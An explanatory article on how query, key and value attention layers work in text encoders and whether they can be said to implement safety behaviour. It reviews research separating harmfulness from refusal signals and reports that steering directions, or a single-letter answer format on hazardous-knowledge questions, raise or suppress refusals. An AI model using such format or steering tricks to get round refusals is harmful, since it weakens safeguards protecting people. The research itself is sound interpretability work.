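# Query, key and value layers in text encoders, and whether they implement safety behaviour

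## What is a text encoder, and what does the claim say?

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) for another system to use. A search engine compares the vectors, a classifier sorts them into categories, and an image generator such as Stable Diffusion uses them as a description of the picture to make. Nearly all current text encoders are transformers, like chat models, but an encoder outputs only vectors and doesn't write a reply.

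Every layer of a transformer contains three weight matrices, called the query, key and value layers, which control how information passes from one word to another. The claim is that in a text encoder these matrices implement safety behaviour, meaning that they are where the model starts to treat harmful prompts differently from harmless ones. Whether this is true depends a good deal on the word "implement", which can mean at least four different things here.

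### From text to vectors

An encoder first splits its text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google encoder with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, an OpenAI system that links texts with images, whose text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. For each token, the encoder looks up a vector called its embedding and adds information about the token's position in the text. At this stage, "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Only the layers that follow add information from the surrounding words.

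*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what layers do in causal language models as a series of additions. Each token position has a running sum, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result back, first through attention and then through an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, or small feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions, so that information about "river" can reach the position of "bank". The MLP then processes each position separately. The vector at a position after a given layer is that token's hidden state. This account leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors, but the encoders discussed here alternate attention and MLP in the same way.

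The residual stream does no processing of its own, and as Elhage and colleagues point out, information stays in it until a later layer deletes it. So if a researcher finds information about harm in the hidden states after the ninth layer, an earlier layer may have produced it instead of the ninth, or it may have been in the embeddings from the start.

The claim also places safety in a fairly small part of the network. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and MLPs that are 3,072 wide. These sizes imply that the query, key and value layers hold about a quarter of the weights in each layer. The output projection, the matrix that writes the result of attention back into the residual stream, holds a twelfth. The MLP, which the claim leaves out, holds the remaining two thirds.

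### Bidirectional and causal attention

In a bidirectional text encoder, attention lets each token draw on every other token, while in a causal one a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. For example, in the sentence "She sat on the bank of the river", a bidirectional model's hidden state for "bank" can include information from "river". A causal model's cannot, at any layer, because "river" comes later, so only the hidden states from "river" onwards can include information from both words. The causal model enforces this restriction with a mask that sets the attention weight from position *i* to position *j* to zero whenever *j* is greater than *i*.

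BERT is bidirectional, and so is the encoder half of T5, a Google model with separate parts for reading and writing text. The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), gives some idea of how much causal masking lowers performance. It compares two single-stack models with the same number of weights and the same amount of computation. One used causal masking throughout, while the other let every input token attend to the whole input. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the causal model scored 74.70 and the other 81.82. On SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, the scores were 61.14 and 78.94.

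Chat models are causal because they produce text one token at a time from left to right. Devlin and colleagues note that researchers often call the bidirectional design a "Transformer encoder" and the left-to-right design a "Transformer decoder". By that usage CLIP's text encoder is a decoder, because Radford and colleagues gave it causal attention to keep open the option of starting from a pretrained language model. It is still a text encoder because its job is to supply vectors to something else.

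The mask also determines which tokens can carry information about a whole prompt. BERT places a special classification token at the start of the text and uses that token's final hidden state to represent the entire input. This would fail in a causal model, because a token at the start could draw on none of the text and only the final token can draw on all of it (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026, *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers*). CLIP therefore takes its summary from a token that marks the end of the text. Short prompts are padded to a standard length with filler tokens, and CLIP has no mask to exclude them from attention, so the filler positions also pick up information about the prompt (*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2024). Anyone looking for signs of harmfulness in a causal encoder has to allow for the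 fact that an early word's hidden state cannot reflect the rest of the prompt.

A model can also change from one type to the other. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) took causal language models, replaced the causal mask with a fully visible one, trained the result as an encoder and averaged its hidden states into a single vector. Other encoders keep the causal mask and use the last token's state. Qwen3 Embedding does this, according to the survey of methods in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026).

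### What the vectors are for

Classification is the simplest use. Devlin and colleagues added a single new weight matrix on top of BERT, with one row for each category, and trained it together with the encoder on labelled examples. A filter that sorts prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones can work the same way. The added matrix produces the verdict, using the information the encoder provides.

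In search, the encoder turns queries and documents into vectors separately, and the system ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The system encodes each document only once, in advance, but has to run each new query through the whole model. Shrestha and colleagues trained their encoders by rewarding similarity between a query and a relevant document and penalising similarity to irrelevant ones.

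*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the steps of image generation. The text encoder turns the prompt into a vector or a sequence of vectors. The generator starts from random noise and removes it gradually. At every step, its denoising network receives the current noisy image, the step number and the encoded prompt. The encoder has usually been trained separately beforehand and its weights stay fixed, so the prompt affects the picture mainly through the encoder's vectors. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) argues that the image model does much of the work of combining the words into a scene, which is one reason to be cautious about attributing the whole system's behaviour to the encoder. Text-to-video generators use encoders in the same role, as *GRAN-TED* (2025) notes.

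The ordinary training of such encoders does not involve safety. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP to match texts to images, using 400 million pairs from the internet. An encoder trained this way may well produce different vectors for violent and peaceful scenes because the pictures differ, but nobody trained it to act on that difference.

Some encoders, however, are trained for safety. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) retrained a CLIP encoder for this purpose and placed it inside two image generators, where it gave the lowest average rate of harmful images among the methods compared. Changing the encoder can evidently change how safe the images are, but the paper compared whole encoders and did not isolate the effect of the query, key and value layers.

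### Chat models as encoders

Early image generators mostly used CLIP-type encoders, later ones used T5, and the most recent often use language models of the kind behind chatbots (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, *i1*, 2026). *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) found that a large T5 encoder remained very competitive, but Krea 2 uses Qwen3-VL, a language model that also accepts images, because it takes a wider range of inputs and handles many languages better. Hugging Face's *Krea 2* documentation names an "Instruct" version of Qwen3-VL, meaning one trained to follow a user's instructions, as a suitable encoder. *SeFi-Image* (2026) also uses the language part of Qwen3-VL, because it copes with long and complicated prompts, and *Lens* (2026) uses GPT-OSS, an OpenAI language model. All three generators use the language model's hidden states rather than a written answer.

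The topic of refusal in text encoders comes from the use of chat models as encoders. Refusal means declining a request in the output, and developers commonly train chat models to refuse requests they consider harmful. A chat model used as an encoder keeps the weight changes from that training, including any changes to the query, key and value layers. This raises the question of whether the safety behaviour also carries over, and whether it is located in those layers. The question hardly arises in this form for the original CLIP or T5, since neither had learned to refuse requests.

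Zeng and colleagues compared an instruction-tuned encoder with its untuned base version in the same image generator and found that the tuning made very little difference to the scores. This is weak evidence about safety behaviour, because the benchmarks measured how well the pictures followed the prompt, how attractive they were and how accurately they rendered written words. They could have missed a difference in how the two encoders handle harmful prompts.

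### The claim in four versions

The claim is that the query, key and value layers of a text encoder implement its safety behaviour. No published paper appears to make this claim in exactly this form, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. The closest published work concerns chat models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) deals with the possibility that a model's safety depends on a handful of attention heads, the separate attention computations that run in parallel within a layer. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) presents evidence that a "safety mechanism" becomes active at particular layers, located by looking for an abrupt shift towards apologetic words in the model's predictions. That method requires a model that predicts words, whereas a text encoder in use outputs only vectors.

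"Layer" is also ambiguous here. In the work on vision-language models it means a whole transformer layer, including the MLP, but in the claim it means the query, key and value weight matrices within one. Each transformer layer has its own three, so the 12-layer CLIP text encoder has 36. To be useful, the claim has to specify a particular matrix or set of matrices. A claim about all 36 would be much less interesting, because disabling them all would stop the tokens from exchanging information and break almost everything the encoder does with a sentence, whether or not it relates to safety.

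That leaves "implement". Four readings follow, each asserting more than the one before, with the evidence that each would need.

1. The layer contains a harmfulness signal, meaning information that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. A simple classifier trained on the layer's vectors would have to sort new prompts correctly, including harmless ones that resemble harmful ones in wording and topic.
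2. The behaviour depends on the layer. Disabling the layer, or replacing its output with the output from a run on a different prompt, would have to change the behaviour more than the same treatment of other parts of the model does.
3. The layer is enough to produce the behaviour. Copying its weights from a safety-trained model into the untrained counterpart would have to bring the behaviour with them.
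4. The layer does this and little else. Disabling it would have to remove the behaviour and leave the encoder's other abilities, over a broad range of tests, roughly as they were.

People often take evidence for a modest reading of the claim as evidence for an ambitious one. *Keep It CALM* (2026), for instance, took prompt vectors from three encoders (two CLIP and one T5) and applied a mathematical operation that targets an "unsafe" component. In all three, the operation changed the vectors of unsafe prompts most and preserved those of harmless prompts better. This is a reason to think that such encoders carry a harmfulness signal. But the operation worked on the encoders' vectors, so the result does not show which layer the signal came from, let alone whether anything depends on it.

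Similarly, showing that a behaviour depends on a component does not establish the stronger readings of the claim. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) disabled attention heads and MLPs in language models one after another and measured how far the hidden states moved along a refusal direction, a direction in which prompts that a model refuses differ from prompts that it answers. The paper presents the result as a list of influential components "rather than fully characterizing the underlying circuit". A component can be influential because it does something general that refusal and other behaviours rely on, such as working out what the sentence is about.

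A reading also does not strictly imply the ones before it. Suppose that two layers can each produce a refusal on their own. Disabling either one changes nothing, because the other still produces the refusal, so a test for dependence would wrongly rule out both.

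## What do the query, key and value layers compute?

Within attention, the query and key layers set how much weight each token gives to every other token, and the value layer and output projection determine what information passes between them. None of these four matrices has any effect on its own. Some changes to one can be offset by changes to another, leaving the model's output the same, so it is hard to say what any single matrix contains.

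### One attention head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the calculation for a translation model, and later transformers use it with small changes. Suppose a prompt has *n* tokens, each with a hidden state of *d* numbers. Stacking the hidden states as rows gives an *n* × *d* matrix X. Each attention head has its own W_Q, W_K and W_V, each with *d* rows and far fewer columns, d_k. In the original model, *d* was 512 and d_k was 64. The head then works in five steps.

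1. It multiplies the hidden states by each matrix: Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V. Every token now has a query, a key and a value, which are the corresponding rows of Q, K and V.
2. It takes the dot product of every query with every key and divides by the square root of d_k. The resulting table of scores is S = QKᵀ/√d_k, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* measures how well the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*.
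3. It applies the softmax function to each row, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the row's total. The results are the attention weights A. They are all positive and add up to one in each row.
4. It uses the weights to average the values. For token *i*, the result is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight in row *i*.
5. It multiplies that result by the output projection W_O, which turns d_k numbers back into *d*, and adds them to the token's residual stream.

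In one line, the head's output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)VW_O.

The division in step 2 keeps the scores from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With d_k at 64, a typical dot product would have a magnitude of about 8, and softmax would often put almost all the weight on one token. They suspected that this would make the gradients very small during training. Dividing by 8 reduces the typical magnitude to about 1.

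In a causal model, the mask works by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax.

### "Kill the process" and "kill the neighbour"

A small example with invented numbers shows how the parts depend on each other. Suppose that a head with d_k = 4 in a bidirectional encoder links a verb to its object, and that the encoder processes two prompts, "kill the process", an ordinary computer instruction, and "kill the neighbour". In both prompts, the query of "kill" and the key of the last word are (2, 0, 0, 0), and the keys of "kill" and "the" are zero. To keep the output to a single number, suppose also that only one component of the values matters and that the output projection passes it on unchanged. This component is −1 for "process", +1 for "neighbour" and 0 for the other words.

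At the position of "kill", the dot products with the three keys are 0, 0 and 4. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 0, 0 and 2. Softmax exponentiates these to get 1, 1 and 7.389, then divides each by their total, 9.389, to give weights of 0.107, 0.107 and 0.787. The head's output is therefore −0.787 for "kill the process" and +0.787 for "kill the neighbour". If this is the encoder's first layer, the hidden state of "kill" is the same in both prompts before attention and differs after it.

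If W_Q is set to zero, all the scores become zero, each word gets a weight of one third, and the output shrinks to −0.333 or +0.333. The head no longer favours any word, but it still passes on some of the distinction because the last word is one of the three it averages. If W_V is set to zero instead, all the values are zero, so the output is zero whatever the weights are.

How this affects the encoder's behaviour depends on which later components use the output. For example, a unit in a later MLP might respond only to inputs above a certain threshold.

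| Change to the head | Output for "process" and "neighbour" | Unit with threshold 0.5 | Unit with threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.787 and +0.787 | tells them apart | tells them apart |
| W_Q set to zero | −0.333 and +0.333 | loses the distinction | tells them apart |
| W_V set to zero | 0 and 0 | loses the distinction | loses the distinction |

A researcher who set W_Q to zero would find that the query layer is necessary in one encoder but not in the other, even though the two attention heads are identical. The result depends partly on the unit that comes after the head.

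Three-word prompts make the query layer look less important than it would be in longer ones. With 17 more words that have zero keys and zero values, the intact head gives the last word a weight of only 0.280, and the head without queries gives it 0.05. The unit with a threshold of 0.2 now also loses the distinction when W_Q is zero. The unit with a threshold of 0.5 fails even with the head intact. To restore the weight of 0.787 among 20 tokens, the score would have to rise from 2 to about 4.25.

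Smaller changes also affect the two layers differently. Halving W_V halves the output, to 0.393, because everything after the softmax is multiplication. Halving W_Q halves the score, which reduces the output only to 0.576.

Many models add a fixed vector, called a bias, to the queries, keys and values. If an experimenter sets W_Q to zero but leaves the bias in place, every token's query equals that bias, and the attention weights can remain uneven. In the three-word example, a query bias of (1, 0, 0, 0) would still give the last word a weight of 0.576.

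### What the head leaves to other components

The output of +0.787 means something like "the object of this verb is a person", not "harmful". If the word "thank" had the same query as "kill", the head would produce the same +0.787 for "thank the neighbour". Only the combination of "kill" with "neighbour" is alarming, and a later component has to form it from the two pieces of information now at the position of "kill".

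Elhage and colleagues note a general limitation of attention heads: once the weight on a source token is fixed, what the head writes depends on that token alone. In small language models, they found that a head that made both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely also had to favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it could not treat the three words as a unit.

In a causal encoder such as CLIP's, "kill" could attend only to itself because it comes first, so the head's output there would be 0 in both prompts. The last word could attend to "kill" instead. "Kill" has the same value in both prompts, so with the same query and key as before, the head's output would be the same at "process" as at "neighbour". The MLP would then combine that output with the last word's own hidden state, which differs between the prompts. A researcher who compared this head's outputs for harmful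 and harmless prompts would find no difference, even though the encoder would need the head to connect the verb with its object.

### Where to read and what to write

The steps above fall into two halves. W_Q and W_K affect the output only through the attention weights, so they determine which tokens the head reads from. W_V and W_O determine what it takes from those tokens and what it writes to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe these as completely separable. Substituting the definitions into the formulas makes this visible:

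scores = X(W_QW_Kᵀ)Xᵀ/√d_k

output = A·X(W_VW_O)

A head's output depends on its four matrices only through two products, one of the query and key layers and the other of the value layer and output projection. Queries, keys and values are intermediate results, and one could calculate the output without forming them. Software keeps the matrices separate to save memory and computation. With hidden states of 768 numbers and a head 64 wide, W_Q and W_K together contain 98,304 numbers, while their 768-by-768 product contains 589,824.

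The two halves can also be studied separately. Elhage and colleagues propose running a model once to record its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs, the output is then a linear function of the input tokens, so any remaining effect comes from the value-output half. In the example, freezing the weight on the last word at 0.787 would let a researcher change that word's value without changing how much the head attends to it.

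Elhage and colleagues analyse models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The algebra for an individual head still applies in larger models, but the neat division between reading and writing doesn't extend across layers, because each layer's queries, keys and values come from a residual stream that already contains what earlier heads have written. Their best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. This takes two layers because a head in the first layer must first write, at each position, which token came just before. The induction head is in the second layer, and its key layer uses that information to find the right position to read from.

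The value layer of an early head can help determine which words a later head attends to. If disabling a value layer in layer 3 changes how an encoder treats harmful prompts, the reason could be that a head in layer 7 now attends to the wrong words.

### Several heads, and heads that share keys

Vaswani and colleagues' encoder had six layers with eight heads each, 48 in total. A single head produces one weighted average per token, which makes it difficult to draw on different kinds of information from different places. With eight heads, one head can link a verb to its object while another draws on the preceding word.

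In the final step, Vaswani and colleagues join the eight heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large output projection. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding up the results, so the heads within a layer work independently. What the claim calls "the query layer" is a row of smaller matrices, one for each head. Setting the whole layer to zero makes every head in it unselective, but the resulting effect might come from only one of them.

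In many chat models, each attention head has its own queries, but groups of heads share one set of keys and one set of values. *GQA* (2023) introduced this design, called grouped-query attention. If there is only one group, all the heads in a layer share the same keys and values, and if there are as many groups as heads, the result is ordinary attention. Sharing reduces memory traffic when a model generates text one token at a time, because the model has to keep loading the keys and values of all the tokens so far. An encoder benefits much less because it processes the whole prompt in parallel, so *GQA* left the self-attention of encoders unchanged.

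Most large language models now use grouped-query attention, according to *HydraHead* (2026). An image generator that uses a chat model as its text encoder therefore probably uses it too, even though the encoder never generates text.

Sharing keys and values between query heads makes the layers harder to compare. In an attention layer with 32 query heads in eight groups, the key and value layers are each a quarter of the size of the query layer. Disabling one head's queries affects only that head, whereas disabling one set of keys affects four heads. Disabling one set of values also affects four, since each set feeds several slices of the output projection, as *TransMLA* (2025) explains. If removing keys does more damage than removing queries in an experiment, the reason may simply be that four times as many heads were disabled.

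### Why the query layer has no fixed content

The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through their product, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. Take any invertible matrix M with d_k rows and columns. Replace W_Q by W_QM, and W_K by W_KM⁻ᵀ, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M, transposed. The new dot products are

(XW_QM)(XW_KM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = XW_Q·M·M⁻¹·W_KᵀXᵀ = QKᵀ

M and its inverse cancel, so every score and everything the model computes afterwards stay the same for every prompt. In the example, M could multiply the first component by 10. The query of "kill" would become (20, 0, 0, 0) and the key of the last word (0.2, 0, 0, 0), and their dot product would still be 4. M could instead swap the first and third components, and both vectors would become (0, 0, 2, 0).

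The value layer and the output projection can be changed together in the same way. Multiplying W_V by an invertible matrix N, and W_O by N⁻¹ from the other side, leaves the output unchanged. If N reverses the sign, for example, the value becomes +1 for "process" and −1 for "neighbour", and the output projection reverses it back. Someone who had concluded from the original version that positive values in this head stand for people would conclude from the new one that negative values do, although the two versions behave identically on every input.

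Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, put this freedom at the number of heads times d_k² for the query-key pair. For a layer with 12 heads of dimension 64, that is 49,152 freely chosen numbers, compared with 589,824 in the whole query layer.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem for the converse. If two attention layers compute exactly the same function, their weights differ only by matrices like M and N for each head and possibly by the order of the heads. The theorem requires all the matrices to have full rank and the query-key products to differ from head to head, which is true of nearly all possible weights. The function an attention layer computes therefore determines the two products for each head, but not how each product splits into its two factors.

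Karbevski and Mijoski take the argument further and remove the query layer. In a layer with one head, one can set W_Q to the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and change W_K to compensate. With several heads, earlier parts of the network must output XW_Q instead of X, and W_K and W_V must change to match. The proofs for several heads assume a network without normalisation, and they make further simplifications for models with many layers. The same reasoning could be used to remove the key or value layer instead.

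They also trained small GPT-style models from scratch without a query layer, on about 29.5 billion tokens of text. After they adjusted the scaling of the scores, a model with 117 million weights matched an ordinary one with 124 million. The reduced model's other layers evidently learned whatever the ordinary model's query layers had learned. The comparison used only the models' loss in predicting text, so it doesn't show whether other behaviours would be preserved equally well. It also didn't test removing the query layer from a finished model, where the remaining weights haven't been trained to compensate.

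### Limits on the freedom

Which matrices M can be depends on how the model represents word order. BERT adds position information to the embeddings, which changes X but not the attention formula, so M can be any invertible matrix. Most recent language models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This changes the product W_QW_Kᵀ to W_QRW_Kᵀ, where R is a rotation matrix, so M cancels only if it commutes with R (MR = RM).

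Rotary encoding rotates the components in pairs, each pair at a different speed. Tran and colleagues show that this limits M to rotating and rescaling each pair separately. A head 64 wide then has 64 free numbers, compared with 4,096 without rotary encoding. In the four-component example, M could still multiply the first pair by 10, but it could no longer swap the first and third components, because they belong to different pairs. The value and output layers keep their full freedom, because rotary encoding does not rotate the values.

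Grouped-query attention adds the further restriction that heads sharing keys must also share M, because changing the keys affects all of them. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves this for rotations, where one matrix can be chosen freely per group instead of per head. Both restrictions still allow rescaling, so even in a chat model with both features, the size of the numbers in the query layer can't be interpreted without the key layer.

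### What a measurement on one layer can show

Setting a head's W_Q to zero gives the same result in every equivalent version of the weights, because zero times M is still zero. Without biases, setting W_K to zero also gives that result, since all the scores are zero either way. The experiment can therefore show that the query-key pair matters, but not that the query layer matters more than the key layer. The same is true of a head's value layer and its slice of the output projection.

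Because a simple classifier trained on the queries can undo M, it can likewise find the same information in every version, as long as its training doesn't favour small weights. This information comes from the hidden states, and the query layer has passed it on.

Measurements based on the size of weights or gradients are much less reliable. A gradient measures how much a small change in a weight would alter the model's error, and researchers often use gradients to rank heads by importance. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) tested these rankings on text-encoder classifiers and other models. Multiplying W_Q by a constant and dividing W_K by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged, but it divides the query gradients by that constant and multiplies the key gradients by it. Kim rescaled the heads this way and compared the three that gradients ranked highest before and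 after. In the median of 66 tests, only one head was in the top three both times. Rankings based on disabling each head and measuring the effect on the output agreed before and after rescaling in every test.

The difference can be large in practice. In one sentiment classifier, Kim removed the 22 heads that gradients rated least important, once using the original weights and once using the rescaled ones. The two lists differed in four heads. The model scored 50.92%, close to guessing, when pruned using the original weights, and 94.84% when pruned using the rescaled ones. This was the most extreme case, and Kim chose the rescaling. The publicly released models in the study were already close to balanced, and factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 were needed to balance their paired matrices. Even so, the mildest rescalings Kim tried changed which heads ranked highest. Kim concludes that a measurement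 on just one of the paired matrices is "a statement about the representation rather than about the head".

Developers also make such changes deliberately. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates the value layer and applies the opposite rotation to the output projection to make a model easier to store at lower precision. Two copies of the same model can therefore have quite different value layers.

The freedom matters most when someone copies weights from one model to another, as one would to test whether a layer is enough to produce a behaviour. Suppose the safety-trained model is the version of the example in which M has swapped the first and third components. Copying only its query layer into the other model would pair the query (0, 0, 2, 0) with the key (2, 0, 0, 0). The score would be 0, and the head would stop linking verbs to objects, although it does so in both original models. A safety-trained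 model usually starts from its counterpart's weights, so the two are unlikely to differ this much, but the risk is serious for models trained separately. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) addresses this by rotating one model's attention heads to match the other's before transferring anything. Copying W_Q and W_K together also avoids the mismatch, but it tests the pair rather than either layer alone.

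One can still learn something about a head from its weights by using a quantity that M and N cannot change. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) derives one that measures how strongly a head can respond to rotary position information, and computing it does not require running the model on any text. In four language models with between 135 million and 7 billion weights, its rank correlation with induction-head behaviour ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. It therefore predicts this behaviour moderately well, though it describes only the head as a whole.

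## Can a text encoder refuse anything?

A text encoder can't refuse in the ordinary sense because it doesn't write replies. However, its vectors can carry a signal that a prompt is harmful, and the system that receives them may respond to that signal. An encoder made from a chat model might also carry some trace of the chat model's refusals. That depends on the position in the prompt where a refusal forms, and on whether the image generator receives the hidden states from that position.

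### Recognising harm and refusing

Chat models sometimes answer a harmful request, or refuse a harmless one because it looks harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used these mistakes to separate recognising harm from refusing. Correct responses can't separate the two, because if a model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, any difference between its hidden states for the two kinds of request could reflect either harm or refusal.

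The experiments used Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 Instruct and Qwen2 Instruct, three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. A chat model normally receives a request inside a template, which adds special tokens before and after the request to show whose turn it is. The tokens after the request, called closing tokens here, come just before the reply. Attention in these models is causal, so only the last token of the request and the tokens after it can draw on the whole request. Zhao and colleagues compared the hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last closing token.

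At each position and in each layer, they calculated the average hidden state of harmful requests that the model had refused, and the average for harmless requests that it had accepted. They then gave the hidden state *h* of every mistaken case a score:

s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

The two μ are the averages, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the hidden states group by harm, a harmful request that the model answered should have a positive score, because it belongs with the other harmful requests. If they group by refusal, its score should be negative.

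At the last token of the request, the requests grouped by whether they were harmful. In all three models, the harmful requests that the model had answered were on average closer to the harmful ones it had refused, and the harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless ones it had answered. At the last closing token, the requests grouped by whether the model had refused them, although in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers.

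Zhao and colleagues also steered the models by adding vectors to their hidden states. They took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request (the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones) and a refusal direction from the last closing token (the average for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones). In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. The two directions have little in common, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

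Since both directions can lead to a refusal, the researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words. They appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved the answers from "No" towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No", which would mean little by itself because "No" was already the correct answer. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction also changed the answers, this time to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

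This is fairly good evidence that these models represent harm separately from the decision to refuse, though the models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Finding a harmfulness signal in an encoder's vectors therefore doesn't establish a tendency to refuse.

### A chat model without a reply

The closing tokens also affected behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The models still refused most of the requests. However, the count included every response that contained a stock refusal phrase, so some of these refusals may have formed only after the model had started to write, a stage that an encoder never reaches.

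An image generator can encode the bare prompt without a chat template. The input then has no closing template tokens, so it lacks the position at which the hidden states grouped by refusal. If the generator does use a chat template, its developers can still discard the hidden states of some template tokens, such as those of the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text.

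Discarding the system prompt's hidden states may not remove its influence, because the tokens of the user's prompt can attend to the system prompt in every layer, and their own hidden states can still reflect it. But they cannot attend to the closing tokens, which come later, so their hidden states are the same whether or not closing tokens follow. If a refusal signal first arises at the closing tokens, a generator can receive it only through those tokens' hidden states.

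It's also unclear what a generator would do with a refusal signal. In a chat model, later layers and the output matrix turn the signal into words such as "I cannot", but a generator has no equivalent mechanism. It learns how to use the encoder's vectors from captions paired with pictures, usually while the encoder's weights stay fixed. If the vectors for violent captions contain a refusal signal and the paired pictures are violent, training would teach the generator to treat the signal as another sign that the picture should be violent. If the developers had removed violent pictures from the training data, the generator would have had little training on such vectors, and their effect would be hard to predict.

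One could test this by adding a chat model's refusal direction to the hidden states of harmless prompts and comparing the resulting images with those produced by a random change of the same size. Zhao and colleagues studied only written replies, so their results leave the question open.

### Refusal and the form of the answer

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that a chat model's refusals also depend on the form of answer the prompt asks for. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question in its original form and again as an open question without answer options. Llama refused in about 10% of its responses to the open questions and Qwen3 in about 1%. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions,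 even for questions they usually refused in open form.

The main cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter. Epifantsev and colleagues took multiple-choice questions whose open-ended versions Llama had refused more often than not, and measured the probability that its reply would start with "I", as most of its refusals do. Adding the letter-only instruction cut this probability from about 0.5 to 0.05. Part of the drop occurred because next-token probabilities must add up to one. The instruction raised the correct letter's probability to about 0.75, which left at most about 0.25 for "I".

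The hidden states are more informative because they show whether the refusal signal itself weakened. At layer 11 of Llama, the hidden states for open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless control prompts, while a set of plainly harmful prompts reached 0.34. The signal was therefore already weak several layers before the correct letter became likely, which happened at layers 15 to 18. In Qwen3, the similarity was also lower in multiple-choice form, but the difference was slight and came from only 67 questions.

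Epifantsev and colleagues also disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed very little. In Qwen3, the refusals did not return. The causal evidence that choosing a letter suppresses refusal therefore comes from only one of the two models, and the effect there is small.

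The models wrote a reply in every condition, so these results don't test a chat model as an encoder. They are still evidence against the idea that a refusal signal is a fixed response to harmful content. If a generator's template contains a system prompt, that prompt also sets a task, which could make the signal weaker or stronger than in an ordinary conversation.

### What an image generator reads

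Most of these generators take one vector per prompt token, and designers must choose which encoder layer it comes from. *GRAN-TED* notes that many use a single deep layer. According to Hugging Face, Krea 2 takes hidden states from twelve layers for every token. A small attention stage combines the twelve, and further layers then let every token draw on all the others, which partly undoes the effect of the causal mask. Lee and colleagues chose this design because the last layer of a language model is optimised to predict the next token, which is not what an image generator needs.

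Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of text encoder matters in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained 27 image generators with 12 different text encoders, keeping the rest of the design, the data and the training recipe the same. GPT-4o judged how well each generator's images matched 1,600 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A generator that used the last layer of T5 scored 0.741. Scores for generators that used Mistral-7B, a language model, varied a good deal depending on which of its layers they used.

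| Hidden states taken from Mistral-7B | Score |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 (the token embeddings) | 0.375 |
| Layer 15 | 0.725 |
| Last layer | 0.675 |
| Average of all layers | 0.731 |
| Average of all layers after normalisation | 0.769 |

The best method rescales each layer's hidden states before averaging them, so that layers with large numbers don't dominate:

c = (1/N) Σ LayerNorm(h_i)

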